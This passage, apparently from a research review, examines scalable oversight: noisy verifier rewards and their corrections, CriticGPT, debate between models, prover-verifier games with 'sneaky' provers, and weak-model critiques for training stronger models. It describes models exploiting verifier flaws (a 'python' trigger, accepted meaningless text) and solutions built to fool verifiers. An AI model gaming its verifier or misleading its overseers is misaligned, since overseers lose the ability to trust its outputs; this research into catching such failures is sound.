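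Some of the apparent tolerance of noise may come from memorisation. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Training on random rewards raised the Qwen model's score on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so less is known about how noise affects other model families.

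### What each correction must know

If a developer knows both t and f, a *backward correction* can make the average reward right again. In its simplest form,

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (t − f)

where the verdict is 1 or 0. This averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With the lenient judge, an accepted answer earns 1.09 and a rejected one −0.73. If t is 0.55 and f is 0.45, the rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, so the average is still right but individual rewards vary enormously. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the researchers who proposed such corrections apply them after it.

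*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that a *forward correction* needs only the false rejection rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates this rate during training by sending about 10 per cent of the rejected answers to a second, small verifier. When the errors depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

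Without a trusted judge, the false rejection rate is also easier to measure than the false acceptance rate. *Where the Verifier Fails* proposes rewriting a correct answer in an equivalent form, so that any rejection must be a mistake. A developer could also alter correct answers to make wrong ones, but these may not resemble the wrong answers the model will learn to write.

Like Natarajan and colleagues' method, both corrections assume that the error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Wrong answer keys break this assumption. In a test where half the keys were wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates, and it still did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction on false acceptances that a model can exploit.

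Developers can also repair the verifier, but they have to know its specific flaws. In the study where half the runs collapsed, the researchers retrained the judge on the meaningless text it had wrongly accepted. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets. A new search then found other text that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75 and 31 per cent of the time.

Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten let the models recover from most of the flaws that had stalled them. To prevent the collapse that "python" caused, they needed it at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A calculator can check sums perfectly that often, but a single perfect verdict on a research-level proof may take expert reviewers months.

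## Using AI assistance to improve the supervisor's verdict

Nobody has a perfect verifier for the hardest tasks, so scalable oversight has AI models do part of the checking. The main methods differ in what the models produce, but in all of them the supervisor still has to judge something.

| Method | What the models produce | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
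| Assisted review | One model writes an answer, another writes comments on its faults | The answer and the comments | Whether each comment is right, and whether the comments missed anything serious |
| Debate | One model defends an answer, another can object to it | The answer and both arguments | Who is right about the disputed point |
| Training for checkable solutions | A strong model learns to write solutions that a small verifier can judge | The solution | Whether the solution is correct |

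### Comments for a human reviewer

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early test of assisted review. Labelers who saw a model's comments found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and gave the answers lower ratings. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, because a labeler who believed every complaint would also mark answers down. To check whether the ratings became more accurate, researchers need answers whose flaws they already know.

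For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) created such answers by paying contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug and then ranked several models' comments on the altered code. RLHF on these rankings produced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that quotes suspect passages and explains what is wrong with them.

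One task asked for a function that opens files only inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT objected that files in a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, could get past the check. A reviewer who had overlooked the flaw could confirm it in seconds.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", so OpenAI had been training on wrongly accepted outputs. But CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs, and when it wrote more comments, it reported more real bugs and more invented ones. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented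 ones.

The contractors who ranked the comments agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. Training on comments about unaltered code also produced worse critics. Judging a comment is therefore hard too when nobody knows whether the fault it describes is real. Inserting bugs avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of bug that a person can think of and understand.

### Settling one disputed point

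Debate relies on the idea that judging a dispute over one point is easier than judging a whole answer. The earlier reader who judged 98 per cent of single steps correctly still made a mistake in most 40-step proofs. If an opponent says that step 23 is wrong, the reader can concentrate on that step.

A debate exposes a wrong answer only if the decisive flaw is small enough to judge by itself, the opponent finds it, and the judge recognises it when shown. Suppose the chances of these are 90, 80 and 90 per cent, each given that the earlier conditions hold. The debate then exposes about 65 per cent of wrong answers, and the judge has to catch the rest unaided. If the opponent raises no objection, the judge must assess the whole answer, with the opponent's silence as the only new evidence.

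*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives examples of success and failure from debates about competition programs. In one problem, a program must build a tree with n nodes whose sizes add up to a given total. A node's size is the number of nodes in the branch that starts there. The total is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, which gives the root size n and the other n − 1 nodes size 1, for a total of 2n − 1. The proposed program rejected only totals below n, so with three nodes it would accept a total of 4, although the minimum is 5.

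Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a three-node input, found that the resulting tree had the wrong total, and rejected the program. The program had in fact failed six of its ten tests.

The argument fails on an even simpler program. It sets m to 1, doubles m for as long as it is smaller than the input, and prints 4 × m. For an input of 0, it prints 4 instead of 1. The critic identified this input, though it wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge didn't check this isolated flaw and replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and would print 1. The program's three lines contain no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99 per cent confidence.

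Sometimes the critic fails. On a maths problem about sharing candy among 25 students, the critic checked the arithmetic and endorsed a wrong answer, 300. Critics also object to correct answers, and these false objections made up 3 to 11 per cent of their decisions on code. In one case, the critic traced a correct program but left out a line that lowers a counter, then repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. A judge can't tell which side is right without redoing the trace.

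Some wrong answers have no single decisive flaw. Suppose a plan depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to be true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 36 per cent, so the plan will probably fail. But the planner can win a dispute over any one assumption. The opponent has to argue about the assumptions together, which again requires the judge to assess the whole plan.

### Debate as a source of labels

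In earlier experiments, debate often helped judges who could not read the passage a question was about. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrank when judges could see the passage, which suggests that the debaters had mainly supplied missing evidence. Their own experiment gave the judge the full problem and the proposed answer, so the judge was limited by ability rather than by missing information.

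The study used 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it exactly matched the correct grid. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

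For comparison, judges also saw the answer alone or with the proposer's one-sided defence. The table shows the share of wrong labels in each case.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Wrong labels: answer only | Wrong labels: one-sided advice | Wrong labels: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 21.7% | 19.5% | 12.1% |
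| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 24.2% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 37.0% | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 25.1% | 23.6% | 22.4% |

The main measure, macro-F1, averages a score for identifying correct answers and a score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over one-sided advice for the first three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had simpler instructions, because those instructions improved the judge's score with one-sided advice.

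Debate improved on one-sided advice mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong programs. About 26 per cent of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong. Its judge approved roughly 61 per cent of these after one-sided advice and 33 per cent after a debate. The share of approved programs that were correct therefore rose from about 81 to 89 per cent. However, a model trained on the judge's labels would still earn a reward for about a third of its wrong programs.

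Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better at spotting wrong answers than a judge who sees only the answer, and if the judge checks what the critic says. For the last two pairs in the table, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also checked less when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. These percentages are approximate because a Claude model classified the judges' behaviour and no person verified the classifications. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

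Rebuttals added almost nothing. Where debate helped, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who read the whole debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. Adding a second proposer to argue for its own answer didn't help either. The useful part of debate was therefore one independent comment on the answer, similar to those CriticGPT wrote for people.

Where debate helped, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. The judge checked the critic's arguments, but its labels were about as good as the critic's own verdicts would have been. That is fine if the critic is trying to find faults. If a developer doesn't trust the critic, the judge has to be able to reject bad objections and notice any the critic left out. This experiment provides little evidence about whether it can, because nobody had trained the models to win debates.

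Nobody trained a model on the resulting labels either. Better labels on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee a better model, because a verifier's error rate can rise once a model learns what the verifier accepts, as the reinforcement learning experiments showed.

Even measuring whether debate helps requires a reliable judge. In an earlier experiment by the same group on the Python tasks in BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the rate of false acceptances from 30 per cent, when the judge saw only the answer, to 90 per cent. The researchers traced this to faulty tasks. One task asked for the dates in a range that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January would give ten dates, but the test required nine. An automated review later flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks.

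### When the capability gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how debate outcomes depend on the models' general ability. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third chose the winner. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, more capable judges chose correctly more often, but more capable debaters were no better at winning.

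The researchers used these trends to estimate how likely *nested oversight* is to succeed. In this method, a trusted model judges a stronger one, which then judges a still stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. They measured the total gap between the trusted model and the strongest one in Elo points, from the rating system used in chess, with ratings taken from a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger model would win about ten votes in eleven.

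For debate, the estimated success rate at a gap of 400 points was 51.7 per cent, and it approached 50 per cent as the gap grew. A judge picking a side at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, so debate had almost stopped helping at 400 points. These estimates are extrapolated from fitted lines, and Engels and colleagues did not test a chain of several models.

The trend may also be too optimistic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved. Better judges may simply have known more of the answers, which would not help them with questions beyond their knowledge.

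The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that a large gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater is less harmful if the judge can still check the disputed point. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, while its debater solved five in eight, but the judge labelled 92 per cent of the answers correctly after a debate. A judge that can't find a puzzle's rule can still easily check an objection to an answer against the example grids.

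Debate also helps less as the gap closes. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, debate's benefit over one-sided advice fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The judge's score with debate hardly changed, but its score without debate rose. So debate helps most when the judge is weak but still strong enough to check the critic.

### When the judge expects the model to be right

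People who review a capable model's work usually expect it to be correct. Recchia and colleagues tested whether simple kinds of assistance still help people with this expectation. They used two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75 per cent of the questions.

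In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then talked to a GPT-3.5 model and could change their answers. Half of them read arguments for both answers before the conversation. Final accuracy was 73 per cent for this group and 69 per cent for the others, but reading the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved on their first answers. Overall, participants were right 71 per cent of the time, which is less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

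The arguments did help when the model was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. Across both groups, people got the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or combined its replies to work out the answer. Noticing contradictions won't work if the model's wrong replies are consistent with each other.

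For the second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the participants also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
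| GPT-4's answer, its research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting GPT-4's answer every time | 75% |

The first 67 participants were slightly less accurate with the research questions (72 per cent) than without them (74 per cent). This difference disappeared among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the questions were likely to help, so some participants may have wasted time on the rest.

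Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their online research than before, even when it was wrong and they could earn the bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that a participant confirmed may have made the conclusion seem more likely. The two best researchers were among the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer. They scored 90 and 88 per cent, but two others in that group scored only 50 and 58, so hiding the answer is not a reliable remedy.

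These results are less favourable than those for model judges in debates, partly because the assistance here was a list of research questions, which showed people where to look but didn't identify a fault. The models are also old, and better ones might write more useful questions. But better models would be right more often, so people would have more reason to trust them and fewer chances to notice a mistake.

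### Solutions written for a weaker verifier

Developers can also train the strong model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school maths and models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model only to get the right final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

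The researchers then trained the strong model against a small verifier in repeated rounds. They rewarded it for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing, which had to be correct when the model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

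The verifiers became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, and the new solutions were correct more often. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax".

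The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier's pretraining compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the strong model's. At a ten-thousandth of the strong model's compute, training was unstable and the solutions were weak and hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the strong model, the solutions were accurate but still hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't check the work at all, and that the strong model can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

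Kirchner and colleagues had the correct answer to every training problem, which they needed to train the verifier and to reward the strong model in both roles. For a new theorem, someone would have to supply that label, and wrong labels could lead training to reward a convincing but invalid proof. In a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws, the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot over the rounds. People may therefore misjudge a solution even when it is easy to read.

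*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check. In the experiments, this made solutions easier to read without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves a human study to future work. The translation must also be faithful, just as Lean code must match the written proof it accompanies. If the translator silently repairs a faulty step, the supervisor may accept the flawed original because the translation is correct.

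## Asking a weak supervisor for critiques instead of verdicts

CriticGPT and the debaters in the previous section commented on an answer to help a weaker judge reach a better verdict. Jin and colleagues reverse the roles by having the weak model write the comments and the strong model decide what to do about them. The weak model therefore doesn't have to judge whether the answer is right.

A *critique* here is a comment on how to revise an answer, without a verdict or a solution. Jin and colleagues argue that a weak critic only has to give a direction that isn't misleading, and doesn't have to solve the task, find every error or plan the revision. For instance, it might say that a condition is missing or that the model should check a boundary case. They compare this to ordinary chatbot use, where people who don't know the solution can still make comments that help the model improve its reply.

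For example, the three-line program from the debate experiment prints 4 instead of 1 when the input is 0. A reviewer who can't write the program or work out the right output could still ask what happens if the input is 0. The strong model could then trace the program and fix it.

A critic's blind spots can also do less harm than a judge's. As a judge, the supervisor who approves induction proofs with no first case would reward that mistake every time. As a critic, the same supervisor wouldn't mention the first case, and the student would keep whatever it already knows about induction. A critic can still do harm by acting on a false belief, for example by telling the student to delete the first case as unnecessary. The student then has to recognise that the advice is bad.

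### Answer, critique, revision

Jin and colleagues first tried the idea without any training. For a question x, a strong model S and a weak model W,

a = S(x)

c = W(x, a)

r = S(x, a, c)

The strong model writes an answer, the weak model writes a critique, and the strong model writes a revised answer after seeing both. The researchers ran up to 16 such chains per question and counted the question as solved if any revised answer was correct. For comparison, the strong model answered the same number of times without a critique.

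Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, critiqued the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond and IFEval. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. Qwen3 1.7B critiqued Qwen3 8B on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, and both models reasoned at length before answering.

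| Answers from the strong model | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 50.51% | 83.84% | 61.61% | 77.82% | 71.67% | 86.67% |
| Revised after the weak model's critique | 51.99% | 90.40% | 72.11% | 90.76% | 75.00% | 90.00% |
| Revised after the "best" critique | 51.52% | 92.42% | 73.81% | 90.94% | – | – |
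| Revised after a random critique | 51.99% | 87.37% | 71.29% | 88.54% | – | – |
| Revised after the "worst" critique | 51.52% | 83.33% | 68.29% | 87.99% | – | – |

For the last three rows, the researchers picked one critique per question and paired it with all of the strong model's first answers. They needed the answer key to choose the "best" and "worst" critiques. Where possible, the "best" critique had turned a wrong answer into a correct one, and the "worst" had done the reverse.

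With one attempt, the clearest gain is 10.5 points on IFEval. The gains on GPQA Diamond (about three questions out of 198) and AIME (45 problems solved instead of 43) could each easily be luck.

On IFEval with one attempt, the best, random and worst critiques should be the same because there is only one to choose from, yet their scores range from 68.29 to 73.81 per cent. Either the scores vary by several points from run to run, or the researchers chose from more chains than their description suggests.

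### What sixteen attempts measure

Picking at random from the four options on each GPQA Diamond question would give at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^16). That is higher than Phi-4's score with or without critiques, because the score rises with the variety of answers as well as with knowledge. Suppose one model always answers the same half of the questions correctly and the other half wrongly, while a second model has an even chance on every question. Both score 50 per cent with one attempt, but with 16 attempts the first still scores 50 per cent and the second scores almost 100.

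A critique could therefore raise the 16-attempt score just by making the strong model change its answer more often. That would fit the GPQA results, where the score rose by 6.6 points with 16 attempts but barely changed with one. A developer without an answer key also has to pick one of the 16 answers, and the score doesn't measure how well they pick.

Each chain also uses the strong model twice, once to answer and once to revise. The next table compares the two methods when the strong model writes the same number of responses in total.

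| Responses from the strong model | GPQA: answers only / with critiques | IFEval: answers only / with critiques | AIME: answers only / with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.12% / 51.99% | 67.99% / 72.11% | 81.67% / 75.00% |
| 4 | 74.75% / 66.67% | 72.33% / 79.71% | 81.67% / 81.67% |
| 8 | 81.31% / 77.27% | 75.53% / 84.64% | 83.33% / 81.67% |
| 16 | 83.84% / 86.36% | 77.82% / 88.05% | 86.67% / 85.00% |

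Critiques still help on IFEval, but on AIME they never beat answering again, and on GPQA Diamond they beat it only at 16 responses. This comparison is somewhat unfair to critiques, because every plain answer counts as an attempt while only half of the responses in the critique chains do. Comparing a single final answer from each method would be fairer.

### How much of the gain comes from the critique

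Jin and colleagues did not test a condition in which the strong model sees its first answer again and revises it without a critique. A model that rereads its own response might notice a missed instruction unaided, and the IFEval results suggest that rereading helps. With the worst critiques, the score at 16 attempts was still 10.2 points above the score with no critique, almost four-fifths of the full gain. Some of those critiques may have been good advice for other answers to the same question, so rereading may not account for all of the 10.2 points.

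The effect of revision without a critique is harder to predict on GPQA Diamond. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models' answers to a sample of these questions became less varied when the prompt included earlier answers, even wrong ones. Such revision might therefore score lower at 16 attempts than answering from scratch.

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing condition, revision with no critique. The study varied the sizes of the models that wrote, criticised and revised responses on five tasks, including scheduling meetings, solving logic puzzles and making programs faster. With a 32-billion-parameter reviser, critiques from a 0.6-billion-parameter model raised scores by 3.7 to 9.7 points over revision alone. This is the best evidence that a much weaker critic can help.

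Making the critic larger helped only a little. On the programming task, the score varied by 4 points across critics of different sizes and by 50 points across revisers. In one schedule, the large critic noticed that one meeting was 15 minutes too short and that another fell outside the person's available hours, while the small critic noticed only the short meeting. However, the researchers limited the schedules to five people and the logic puzzles to ten cells, so these tasks may not have been far beyond the small critic.

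*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) compared feedback with unguided retries. A student model had up to ten attempts at each problem, and 13 models took turns as student and teacher. The table shows the share of problems solved by the tenth attempt.

| Task | Retries without feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
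| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

Good feedback clearly helped students more than extra attempts alone, although choosing the best teacher after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. When the researchers compared pairs of teachers for the same student, the one that solved fewer problems itself was the better teacher in 29 to 41 per cent of cases. This supports Jin and colleagues' view that criticising and solving are different abilities.

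Cupiał and colleagues used a reliable verifier throughout. The teacher commented only after the verifier had marked an answer wrong, and the exchange ended as soon as the answer was right. A comment was therefore a reliable sign to the student that its answer was wrong, and no comment could lead it to change a correct answer. A weak supervisor without a verifier has to comment on correct answers too.

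### Misleading critiques

Whether critiques help overall depends on how often they repair wrong answers and how often they spoil correct ones. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, d the share of those that become wrong after revision, and g the share of wrong answers that become correct. Then

accuracy after revision = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)g

so revision helps only if g/d is greater than p/(1 − p). If half the first answers are correct, g only has to exceed d. If 90 per cent are correct, g has to be more than nine times d. With d at 10 per cent, critiques would have to repair over 90 per cent of the wrong answers just to break even. A critic that helps a mediocre student can therefore hurt a better one, unless the better student is also better at ignoring bad advice.

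Strong models sometimes adopt a wrong answer suggested to them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions by attributing a wrong option to an expert, a student, another AI or the majority. The models switched to that option on 10 per cent (GPT-5.4) to 28 per cent (a Qwen model) of the questions they had answered correctly without the hint. A critique that names a wrong answer could have the same effect.

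A supervisor can make a model abandon a correct answer merely by expressing doubt. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", while critiques of its reasoning rarely had this effect. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in small models, pushback turned correct answers wrong at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones, and that the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even equal rates would lower the accuracy of a model that is right more than half the time.

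In translation, too, there is less to fix when the first answer is good. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), the average translation quality score fell from 83.46 to 82.13 after one round of critique and revision, and strong translations were at risk of being over-edited.

Yang, Harris and colleagues scored samples of critiques by hand to find out how often they were misleading. On the logic puzzles, 36 per cent of the 0.6-billion-parameter critic's comments contained misleading advice, and the rate for the 32-billion-parameter critic was still 30 per cent.

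The researchers also examined 50 cases in which a 0.6-billion-parameter reviser had made a response worse. In 41 of them, the critique was acceptable, but the reviser changed parts that were already correct. The other nine involved a misleading critique. The 32-billion-parameter reviser ignored the bad advice in all nine, but the researchers had selected cases where the large reviser did better than the small one, so the sample can't show how often large revisers follow bad advice.

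### Training on the critiques

Jin and colleagues' training method, on-policy critique distillation, aims to give the strong model the benefit of critiques without needing a critic after training. "On-policy" means that the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Each round has four steps.

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it.
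3. A filter keeps the original answer and its critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric for being relevant and useful.
4. The strong model trains to predict each word of its original answer, without the critique, as it would with the critique in view.

For the last step, let Pₜ be the model's probabilities for the next token at position t, given the question and the answer so far. Let Qₜ be the same model's probabilities when it also has the critique. The objective is to minimise

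loss = average over kept examples of Σₜ KL( Pₜ ‖ Qₜ )

KL( P ‖ Q ) = Σᵥ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where v runs over the possible tokens. Suppose the model is about to continue a faulty argument and gives "So" a probability of 0.9 and "But" 0.1. With a critique that mentions a missing condition, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty at that position is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Training treats Q as fixed and moves P towards it, so the model becomes more likely to write "But" unprompted.

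The revised answer serves only as a test for the filter. The loss covers only predictions of the original answer, including the part after a mistake, so the method works only if the critique changes the model's predictions in the right places.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this with a similar objective. Giving a model a critique changed its predictions at known errors, while giving it the reference solution barely changed them. In logic puzzles, with the critique, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the most likely continuation at 23.9 per cent of the positions they examined after errors, compared with 7.7 per cent after correct sentences. With the reference solution, the figure was 4.9 per cent after both.

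They also separated the critique's quotation of the faulty sentence from its explanation of the fault, both of which are missing from a vague request to check the reasoning. The quotation mainly determined where the model's predictions changed, while the explanation turned the model away from the error.

All the critics in that study saw the reference solution, but the small ones still did poorly. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence at or near a real error in 57 to 67 per cent of the wrong answers, while Qwen3 1.7B did so in only 18 to 21 per cent. The critic in Jin and colleagues' reasoning experiment was the base version of Qwen3 1.7B, and it had no reference solution.

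### What the training results support

For instruction following, Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on 2,500 examples with critiques from a finetuned Phi-4-mini. Without a critic at test time, Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60 per cent to a peak of 68.74 and ended at 68.69. This gain was about two-thirds of the one that live critiques had produced.

The reasoning experiment used 250 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set. Qwen3 4B trained on 129 of them, with Qwen3 1.7B as critic. After every round, Qwen3 4B answered each of the other 121 questions eight times.

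| | Average accuracy | Correct in any of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.22% | 70.25% |
| After round 6 (highest average accuracy) | 42.67% | 73.55% |
| After round 10 (final) | 39.26% | 76.86% |

The final gain in average accuracy is one point. With 968 sampled answers per round, the standard error of a difference between two rounds could be as much as 2.2 points, so the final gain is indistinguishable from zero. The peak gain is larger, at 4.5 points, but it is the highest of ten results, and identifying it required correct answers to the held-out questions. In their summary, Jin and colleagues report the 42.67 per cent and the 76.86 per cent together, though no single version of the model achieved both.

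By the end of training, the model was more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right but barely more accurate on average. This again suggests that its answers became more varied, since random guessing would score 90 per cent on the eight-attempt measure. The training loss also rose fourfold, but it fell steadily in the instruction-following experiment. Jin and colleagues suggest that weak critiques are a noisier signal for scientific reasoning.

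The filter is a bigger problem for the claim that this is weak supervision, because deciding which critiques to keep requires knowing whether each revised answer is correct. Jin and colleagues present their method as suited to tasks where reliable labels may be unavailable, but it needs the correct answer to every training question. They don't say who or what applies the rubric.

The outcome check is also a loose test of a critique. If the first answer was already correct, a critique passes as long as the answer stays correct. On a four-option question, a critique that only makes the model drop a wrong answer and pick another option at random would pass a third of the time.

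A developer who has the correct answers could use them directly as rewards, and Jin and colleagues report no comparison with that or any other training method. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), an earlier study, suggests that critiques may add only a small benefit. In it, Qwen3 8B learned from revisions that a weaker model had written using critiques and correct answers. Its average accuracy rose by 12.3 points, but it finished only 1.8 points ahead of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

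Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, give another reason to want such comparisons. They studied two related methods that train a model to match the predictions it makes when given extra information, such as a correct solution. On new programming problems, one of these methods lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of all three by 2.6 to 4.9 points. They didn't test critiques from a weak model, and Maniparambil and colleagues' results suggest that critiques may work better than solutions.

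### A test without correct answers

To show that weak critiques can replace verdicts, researchers would have to use the correct answers only for the final score. That rules out the outcome filter and choosing the best training round afterwards. The weak model could filter its own critiques by judging the revised answers, but this brings back the verdicts the method was meant to avoid. For example, a supervisor who doesn't notice when a proof lacks its first case would keep critiques that lead to such proofs.

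A stronger model could judge the revisions instead, if developers trust one, but the choice of judge can change the results. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 assess the same revisions by five models on 1,000 reasoning cases. Three of the five models fell into a different category of behaviour under GPT-5.2.

For writing and other tasks with no checkable answer, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes asking whether the writer acted on the critique and improved the aspect it addressed. This is narrower than asking whether the whole response is good, but someone still has to answer it correctly. Improving one aspect also doesn't make the whole response good, since a proof can become clearer and still be wrong.

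Dropping the filter would be the most direct test. It would work only if critiques helped more often than they misled, which nobody could confirm during training.

The comparison conditions matter as much as the filter, and those used in *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) would also work for critiques. The study gave a strong model either a weak model's draft, an empty draft in the same format, or only the question. On GPQA Diamond, the content of the weak drafts made no significant difference, because the strong model mostly solved the questions afresh. On programming problems, the strong model did worse with weak drafts than with empty ones.

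| What the strong model has on its second pass | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| Only the question | The benefit of a fresh attempt |
| Its first answer | The benefit of looking again |
| Its first answer and a generic request to check it | The effect of expressing doubt |
| Its first answer and a critique of an unrelated answer | The effect of any detailed criticism |
| Its first answer and the weak model's critique | The full method |

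Each condition should produce one final answer per question, chosen without the answer key, and researchers should count wrong answers that were corrected separately from right answers that were made wrong. They should also report results on the questions that the weak model can't solve. Qwen3 1.7B solved 40 per cent of the AIME problems in one attempt and 73 per cent within 16 attempts, so it may have known the answers to some of the problems on which it gave critiques. If most of the improvement came from those problems, the critic would have been passing on its own solutions, which is much closer to supplying labels than to giving critiques.

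## Correcting weak labels with the strong model's own knowledge

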